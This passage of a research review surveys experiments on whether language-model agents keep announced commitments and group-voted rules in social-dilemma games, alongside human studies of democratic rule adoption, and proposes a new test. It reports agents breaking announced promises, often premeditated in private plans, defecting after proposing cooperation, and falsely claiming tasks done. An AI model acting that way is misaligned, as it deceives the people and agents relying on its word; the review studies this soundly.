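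| Agent doesn't gain, group gains | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

Breaking some of these promises helps the whole group. Suppose three agents share a lake with a catch limit of 9 fish, and one has announced a catch of 2 while the others have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, the total is 10 and everyone gets nothing. If the first agent takes 1 fish instead, the total is 9, so the lake survives and the agent keeps its fish.

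Llama-3.3-70B often departed from its stated choice in ways that helped the group. Whenever it announced that it would order the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma, it ordered the cheap one. In that game and the public goods game, all of GPT-5's and GPT-5-mini's departures hurt the group.

The first category in the table is too lenient on the fishing agents, because the game measures group welfare only by whether the lake survives. An agent that announces 0 fish and takes 5 counts as harming nobody as long as the total catch stays under the limit, even though the same act would be cheating in a village with an agreed quota.

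A language-model judge also read the agents' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. About half never mentioned the announcement, with the share ranging from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign of unreflective payoff-seeking more than deliberate deceit. That's plausible, but the agents were prompted only for "brief reasoning", and an agent could have considered the announcement without mentioning it in a brief explanation.

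### Promises the agents made themselves

Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own as well. But agents might keep their own commitments more or less often than assigned ones. Many assigned announcements were foolish, such as a promise of maximum effort in the weakest-link game when another player has announced zero, and an agent that chose its own could avoid promises like that. It could also choose announcements to mislead the other players, and would then break more of them.

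Most of the same researchers later tested this, with newer models. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it intends, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents announce their actions in turn, and each sees the announcements before its own.
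3. Each agent privately chooses its action, with its own plan and everyone's announcements in front of it.

Each agent then sees all the actions and payoffs and rates how much it trusts each of the others. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in the first round, followed by the average over all ten rounds.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
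| Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% / 29% | 60% / 62% | 98% / 66% |
| Diner's Dilemma | 90% / 97% | 100% / 27% | 96% / 98% |
| El Farol Bar | 46% / 49% | 39% / 37% | 100% / 99% |
| Fishing | 86% / 74% | 95% / 54% | 31% / 10% |
| Public goods | 97% / 26% | 100% / 20% | 89% / 88% |
| Weakest link | 57% / 15% | 0% / 0% | 72% / 25% |

In the first round, which is the fairest comparison with the one-round games, models broke their own promises about 70% of the time on average, as the researchers had predicted. In the one-round games, the rate for assigned announcements was 57% in groups of five. The two experiments didn't use the same models, so the figures don't show that self-made promises are weaker.

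In the weakest-link game, no player can gain by making less effort than all the others, so the theory of cheap talk would lead us to expect players to keep their promises. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all of its promises in this game, but GPT-5.2 broke more than half of its first-round promises, so aligned interests weren't enough to make every model keep its word.

No model was simply honest or dishonest. In the first round alone, Claude ranged from no broken promises to nothing but broken promises. Over ten rounds, Llama ranged from 10% to 99%. (The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but the two ends belong to Claude and Llama.)

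### Becoming honest without becoming cooperative

In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents kept ordering the expensive dish but stopped announcing the cheap one. The share of announcements they broke therefore fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second. Their average payoff stayed at about 2.00 throughout, the amount each diner gets when everyone orders the expensive dish.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in the public goods game. Its rate of broken promises fell from 97% to 5%, but its final payoffs imply that its agents were contributing an average of 0.06 of their 5 tokens. Claude's agents became more honest and more generous, giving about 2 tokens each by the last round.

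Llama's agents had a say-do gap of 98% in the Diner's Dilemma because they repeatedly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned nearly as much as a fully cooperative group can. Judged by the say-do gap alone, they were as bad as GPT-5.2's agents, which announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one.

None of these first-round announcements helped a neighbor much in predicting what an agent would do next. All of the Claude diners said they would order the cheap dish, as in Village C, but none of them did.

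### Did they plan it?

*When Agents Lie* counts a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from what it then announced. In the games with the most broken announcements, such as the Diner's Dilemma for GPT-5.2 and El Farol for Llama, more than 96% were premeditated. Across all 18 combinations of model and game, roughly four in five were.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT-5.2's public announcement predicted its action better than its private plan did, matching it in 71% of cases compared with 54%. The model seems to have changed its plan after receiving the other agents' messages, and only 4.5% of its broken promises in that game were premeditated.

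We should be careful with the word "premeditated" for another reason. The model generated the plan on request, and the prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. The last prompt included the agent's plan and called for its "ACTUAL action", with a note in capitals that the choice was private. An agent that reads "I'll announce CHEAP but choose EXPENSIVE" just before it chooses may be following that text as much as carrying out a scheme.

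### One model's promise is another model's chatter

Shi and colleagues also mixed two models in one group. One Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Among GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned 0.82 while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37. According to the researchers, this happens because Llama treats announcements as binding while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as cheap talk, so Llama orders the cheap dish when its neighbors say they will and ends up paying for their expensive ones.

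That fits the payoffs, but it doesn't fit the all-Llama groups, where agents ordered the cheap dish even after their neighbors announced the expensive one. Llama may simply tend to cooperate. The pattern also didn't hold in groups of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, where the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the others. The models fairly clearly respond to announcements differently, but it's less clear how each one interprets them.

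### When every agent says yes

A real experiment in November 2026 produced a case like Village C. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to ignore it. They then gave each model a workplace scenario with several options, only some of which complied with the policy, and challenged its choice in a follow-up message. A separate model scored the strength of each opening commitment from 1 to 5.

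| Model | Runs with a strong commitment (4 or 5) | Average score | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 4.98 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 4.94 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 4.90 | 6.2% |

These agents mostly kept their commitments, a far better record than in the six games. But every run began with a strong commitment, so the say-do gap equals the violation rate. Kang and colleagues conclude that asking an agent whether it will comply is uninformative when every agent says yes.

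The agents in the table had a description of themselves as compliance-minded assistants and a few memories of having resisted pressure. Without this material, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to 91.2%, but its stated commitment was still strong every time.

The scores might still predict compliance slightly. The three models rank in the same order by average score as by compliance, though with so few models this could easily be luck. Comparing runs that scored 4 with runs that scored 5 would show whether higher scores also go with higher compliance within a model.

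These were imposed rules, so the low violation rates aren't evidence about adopted ones.

### Saying sorry and doing it again

Testing whether a statement predicts an action requires agents that sometimes make the statement and sometimes don't. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) has such data for apologies. The experimenters tell two copies of a model that they have just played a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and make up the result. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent decides whether to apologize, sees the other's message and then chooses whether to cooperate.

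| Model and supposed previous round | Cooperated after apologizing | Cooperated without apologizing | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, had defected alone | 73% | 41% | +32 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, both had defected | 79% | 51% | +28 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, had cooperated alone | 48% | 68% | −20 points |
| Mistral Large 3, both had defected | 49% | 94% | −45 points |

Claude was more likely to cooperate after apologizing for a defection, but less likely to cooperate after apologizing when it hadn't defected. After both agents had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologized. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologized after almost every defection, so there are too few defections without an apology for comparison, and their neighbors learned nothing from the apology itself. Their neighbors could still trust them, because after defecting alone, GPT-5.5 went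 on to cooperate 96% of the time and Gemini 99%.

These figures are associations. They combine different payoffs and, in most cases, different made-up histories, some of which may have encouraged both apologies and cooperation.

Many of the messages contained a promise as well as an apology. In one exchange, a Mistral agent expressed regret and wrote "Let's cooperate next round", but both agents then defected. In another, a Claude agent proposed that both choose the cooperative option, then defected while its partner cooperated. Ufeoshi and colleagues warn that these selected examples don't show how common such reversals are.

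The Claude exchange may not be a betrayal. The partner had proposed that both choose the defecting option, mislabeling it as the cooperative one, and each agent then did what the other had suggested. In a further experiment, Mistral agents that had just been exploited spoke of rebuilding cooperation but recommended that both sides choose the defecting option, and chose it themselves in all 30 cases. Whether this counts toward the say-do gap depends on whether the researcher compares their choice with the option they recommended or with their stated aim of cooperating.

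### From an announcement to a group's rule

Agents in the games broke their promises at a rate of 70%, but this doesn't show that they will ignore any rule they vote for. A voted rule differs from an announcement in some ways that could make agents more likely to comply and others that could make them less likely.

Keeping the commitment in view may help less than hoped. The agents in *When Agents Lie* could see their own announcements when they chose their actions. After the first round, they could also see that everyone's actions were eventually revealed, yet many kept breaking their word. A catch limit repeated in every prompt could fail in the same way, even in a village that publishes every catch.

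On the other hand, those prompts told agents to maximize their payoff and distinguished what they said from what they "actually" did. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested this sort of wording in a public goods game where agents could pledge a contribution. Instructions that ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it affected free-riding about three times as strongly as the incentives did. The study measured contributions, not broken pledges. A prompt that presents the limit as the community's decision could plausibly produce much better compliance than one that presents it as a move in a strategic game.

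An announcement is also easy to revise. Claude's diners closed the gap between what they said and what they ordered by announcing the expensive dish, which upset no one's expectations and carried no penalty. A fisher under a voted quota of 10 tons can't make a 15-ton catch compliant by announcing it. It has to stay within the quota, break it or persuade the others to change it. The falling rates of broken promises over ten rounds therefore don't suggest that compliance with a fixed rule would improve with practice.

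A quota also binds everyone, and an agent that expects its neighbors to comply has a better reason to comply than one that has only stated a plan. Talk sometimes builds that expectation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents cited their peaceful record in public messages, which encouraged further restraint, and communication reduced war overall. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), one exchange of messages before a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also raised people's cooperation with a chatbot from 49% to 84%.

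Even a perfect measurement of a model's behavior in one game might not predict its behavior in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how manipulative they were in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. The results for Llama above also suggest that a model that keeps its commitments about fishing may not keep those about taxes.

Some promises fail because the agent has no means of keeping them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied such promises, such as an agent offering to send a reminder tomorrow when it can't run until the user writes again. With no suitable tools and no explanation of their limits, four small open models made such promises, or claimed to have already done the task, in 45.9% of responses. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. A villager that votes for a levy it has no way of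 paying is making the same kind of promise, so it would be unfair to count it as a cheat.

Finally, a vote can itself be a stated commitment, and researchers could score it with the prediction formula if enough agents vote against the rule. Unanimous votes would raise the same problem as in Village C. Project Sid's records of votes and payments might allow this scoring, and in GovSim's conversations, the agents that never agreed to the limit could serve as a comparison group. Researchers would have to compare agents that face the same temptation, since a fisher that votes against a quota may already have been inclined to catch more.

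## Whether voting for a rule makes agents follow it more

An agent that votes for a fishing quota may have planned to fish modestly anyway. Such agents are more likely to end up in groups that choose quotas, so those groups may overfish less than groups that have a quota imposed on them, even if the vote itself changed nothing. Economists call this the selection problem. A fair test keeps the rule and the voters the same and changes only who made the decision.

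### When a computer overrides the vote

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, ran such a test on 276 students at Brown University. Groups of four played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, changing partners every round. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 60 points to 48.

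The fine made cooperation worthwhile only for a player who was nearly certain of the partner. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating pays more when

50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p), or p > 0.94

After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count each group's ballots. If it did not count them, it also decided at random whether the fine would apply to the group. Players learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had counted, then played ten more rounds. The table shows how often players in groups with the fine cooperated in the first of those rounds.

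| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Voted against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of voting because groups that chose the fine had more players who had voted for it (76%, against 52% where the computer imposed it). The top row compares people who cast the same vote, and they still cooperated 24 percentage points more often when the group's decision had counted. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 66% of that difference to the fine itself, 26% to the group having chosen it, and 8% to differences between the players in the two sets of groups.

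A successful vote also tells players that others support the fine, which is a reason to trust them. In follow-up sessions with 148 students, the computer imposed the fine on some groups after telling them that at least two of the four members had voted for it. Players who had voted for it themselves cooperated 62.5% of the time, so the information explains only about a fifth of the 24-point gap. (These sessions took place about three years after the ones they were compared with.)

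Nobody could break this rule, because the software applied the fine automatically. The experiment measured whether people cooperate more under an incentive they chose, which is similar to but not the same as following a rule.

### Mixed results in later experiments

In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) developed a method that works even if people don't vote in the groups where a rule is imposed. It weights yes-voters and no-voters by their shares of the whole population. In the earlier data, this weighting reduced the gap from a raw 22 points to 13, which was still statistically significant.

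They then asked 216 students to add up numbers for 20 minutes. Some groups of three first voted on whether to receive a flat payment or 25 pence per correct answer. Groups that chose payment per answer got about seven more answers right than groups that had it imposed. After the reweighting, the difference was 3.5 answers and could have been due to chance. Nobody's pay in this task depended on anyone else's work, so voting may matter mainly where the best choice depends on what others will do, as it does in a shared lake.

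In *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, Gallier (2017) used a rule that people could break. Groups of three decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to a shared pot. The rule told everyone to contribute all 20, with a fine of 4 tokens for contributing less. A player gained 10 tokens by keeping all 20, which was more than the fine, so breaking the rule was still profitable. The table shows average contributions in the first round with the rule.

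| | Group chose the rule | Computer imposed it, and players knew a majority had wanted it | Computer imposed it, and the vote stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the rule | 16.4 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Voted against the rule | 14.7 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

People who had voted for the rule followed it about equally well in all three cases. Those who had voted against it gave far more when the group's decision counted. This is the opposite of the pattern at Brown, where only yes-voters responded in the first round. But the 2.0 is an average of four people. Across all participants, the effect of choosing democratically was about 1 token and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

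*Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, a review by Markussen and Tyran (2023), lists about two dozen experiments in which people cooperated more under rules or leaders chosen by vote, and about a dozen with mixed or no effects. In *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values*, Vollan, Landmann and colleagues found that imposed rules worked better in China than ones chosen by vote, arguably because many participants placed a high value on obeying authority.

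Language models might resemble those participants more than they resemble the Brown students, because developers train them to follow instructions. Even so, human results are a poor guide to how models behave. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of twelve models reproduced the well-known decline in people's contributions over repeated public goods games. Seven of the eleven models with complete data contributed more at the end than at the start.

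### Obedience to the prompt

An agent that keeps its group's rule may do so only because it follows whatever rule is in its prompt, no matter who wrote it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, provide good evidence that this can happen. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly. The prompt told the assistant to be cost-conscious, and one version added that a state regulation "now requires" certified suppliers for purchases this large.

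Ten of the twelve models obeyed the regulation every time, and the other two obeyed it in 96% and 83% of cases, even though none of them had voted for it. So if a group of agents obeyed its own quota this well, that would not show that voting had helped.

But compliance depended heavily on the wording. When the prompt only mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. Adding a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed to the command lowered compliance in seven models, and Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. The models may have treated the fine as a price for breaking the rule.

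Other evidence on whether agents follow imposed written rules is also mixed. In the simulated markets described earlier, a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), agents with a constitution in their prompt violated policy less often than agents under a guard written in code. The two groups also had different information about the policy, so the result doesn't show that text works better than code. Some models in some settings thus have a strong tendency to obey their prompts, but not so consistently that voting on a rule couldn't make a difference.

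The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | If it matters that the group adopted the rule | If only the rule's text matters |
|---|---|---|
| Label the same rule as imposed | Compliance falls | No change |
| Delete the rule after the vote but keep a record of the vote | Some compliance remains | Agents behave as if there were no rule |
| Take agents that voted against the rule and compare chosen with imposed | They may comply more when the group chose it | No difference |

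The deletion test is the hardest to interpret because the rule is still in the prompt if the record includes the quota, and if it doesn't, an agent may overfish because it no longer knows the limit. The best version would remove the instruction to follow the limit and leave the number only in the agent's notes about the ballot.

People remember voting, but a typical language-model agent knows about an earlier vote only if the program puts a record of it in the prompt, so any effect of adoption must also come through the prompt. The disagreement is over whether agents respond only to the rule or also to information about where it came from.

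A note at the top of the prompt could reverse how agents in Rehm's fishery voted on their own removal, so the phrase "your group voted for this" could plausibly change behavior whether or not a vote took place. Some labels have no effect, however. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), telling agents that their opponents were human, AI or unknown made no difference in five of six models. Those models cooperated 96–100% of the time in every condition, which left little room for a label to raise cooperation.

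### The arm missing from Project Sid

*Project Sid* changed the tax law and how agents received it at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The last row of the table shows the missing comparison that would separate them.

| Text in force | How it came about | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Designers wrote it, and it stayed frozen after the vote | About 20% |
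| 5–10% | Villagers voted for it | 9% |
| 5–10% | Designers impose it without a vote | Not tested |

If villagers in the last row also paid 9%, the text would explain the whole drop. If they paid 14%, the vote would have made agents follow the new rate more closely. We can't tell which is true from the frozen constitution, which shows only that agents exposed to the same campaign paid more when the text required more.

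Taking part in amending the law didn't lower payments when the text stayed the same, which is slight evidence against one version of the adoption explanation. But those villagers may not have known that their amendments would have passed, so they had no clear reason to treat the lower rate as the group's decision.

AgentElect compares elected leaders with fixed ones, but the leaders also differed in personality and agenda, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting either.

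### Constitutions from a vote and from a search

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, come closest to comparing adopted and imposed rules. They put six agents running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B into three environments: a grid where two teams gathered materials for building projects, a public goods game and a trading market. In each environment, they ran ten simulations with no constitution, ten with a constitution the agents wrote and ten with one that an outside search had found.

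Agents that wrote their own rules started with none. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, and a majority vote decided which to adopt. The outside search used a language model to generate and improve candidate constitutions over 30 iterations before the experiment began. Agents then received the best one and couldn't amend it.

The researchers scored each group with a formula:

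stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × harm

The searched constitution did better in the public goods game (0.472 against 0.376) and on the grid (by 0.139). In the trading market, all three conditions scored between 0.419 and 0.438, with no significant differences.

These scores measure how well the group did, and the main results don't include how often agents obeyed either constitution. Some rules also required more than others. In the public goods game, one searched rule required agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens each round, while one voted rule required at least 7. If all six agents complied, they would contribute 60 tokens a round under the first rule but could contribute as few as 42 under the second. The group with the searched rule could therefore score higher even if voting made agents more obedient.

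Timing could add to the gap, because the searched constitution applied from the first turn, while the agents that wrote their own began without rules. An overseer also removed one agent every ten turns. According to the main text, this was the agent that contributed least, so removal would punish agents for breaking a contribution rule. But the appendix describes the overseer removing the poorest player in the public goods game, which would often punish agents for following such a rule.

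The best evidence about obedience comes from a further set of runs in which the researchers changed how much the pot multiplied contributions.

| Pot multiplied by | No constitution | Voted constitution | Searched constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, contributing loses tokens: if all six agents put in 10, each gets back only 7.5. The researchers kept the constitution from the game with a multiplier of 1.5, and the groups using it scored almost the same as before while the others improved. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that the rules forced agents to keep cooperating. Agents still chose their own contributions, so the rules could have this effect only if agents obeyed them. This suggests that agents followed rules nobody in their group had voted for, even though doing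 so left the whole group worse off.

GPT-OSS-120B is particularly obedient. In the four purchasing tests that Okamoto and colleagues use to compare models, it chose a certified supplier at least 96% of the time, even when the prompt described certification as optional but threatened a large fine. If it complies as often in other settings, a vote could hardly raise its compliance further.

Niranjani and colleagues also report that no group of agents proposed a punishment rule in 30 runs, whereas the search found one that told agents to spend a token punishing anyone who gave less than the maximum. However, their examples of voted rules include "5% penalty for contributions below threshold". The agents did propose penalties, but apparently none that required spending tokens to impose, which was the only kind of punishment the public goods game allowed.

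### A test that would settle the question

A limited search of research papers found no experiment that tested language-model agents on the same rule both when their group chose it and when it was imposed. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, and it could solve the selection problem better than any experiment on people, because researchers can copy an agent and test the copies under both conditions.

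Suppose five agents share GovSim's lake and vote on one fixed sentence: "Each fisher may take at most 8 tons a month." The ballot should be secret, since four of the six models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tended to conform more when votes were public. If a majority supports the limit, the researchers save everything the agents know and run the next month in several versions:

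- The agents learn that the limit applies because their vote counted.
- They learn that the organizers ignored the vote and imposed the same limit.
- The researchers return to the moment before the ballot and impose the limit without holding one.
- The vote counts, but one agent's record of its own ballot changes from yes to no, or the reverse.

The first two versions contain exactly the same voters, so selection can't explain a difference between them. Agents in both should also be told that a majority supported the limit, so that they have the same reason to expect restraint from their neighbors. The third version is needed because, as Dal Bó and colleagues warn, having a vote overridden may change behavior by itself. The fourth would show whether agents try to be consistent with their own votes or accept the group's decision whichever way they voted.

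The limit should appear in the same place and in the same words every time, and only the sentence about its origin should change. Researchers should try several wordings of that sentence, because in experiments by Shen and colleagues, even neutral statements about agents' relationships changed how groups managed the lake. Researchers should also avoid naming a famous game, because, as Anagnou and Salge note, a model is likely to recognize "You are participating in a public goods game" from its training data. That data might also include the claim that people cooperate more after a vote, and the model might act accordingly.

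The comparison should use how far each agent's requested catch exceeds 8 tons in the first month, because in later months agents also react to what their neighbors caught, and the copies diverge.

The test needs a model and a wording that produce some breaches when the limit is imposed. If compliance were already 100%, voting could not raise it, and finding no difference would mean very little. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, always obeyed the purchasing regulation when the prompt stated it as a command, but only 60% of the time when the prompt stated it neutrally.

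If agents complied equally in the first two versions, that would favor the prompt-obedience explanation, while more compliance after a vote that counted would show that the rule's origin matters. Agents might also comply more with the organizers' limit, as the participants in China did. This is plausible for models such as GPT-OSS-120B, whose training emphasizes an instruction hierarchy, in which some sources of instructions take priority over others.

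If voting raised compliance from 60% to 70%, a test would need about 350 independent agents per version for the usual 80% chance of detecting it. An effect as large as the one among yes-voters at Brown would take only about 50. Comparing copies of the same agent should reduce these numbers, but using agents that have talked to one another increases them, because those agents aren't independent. Either way, the test would need many more groups than the four runs per condition in Project Sid.
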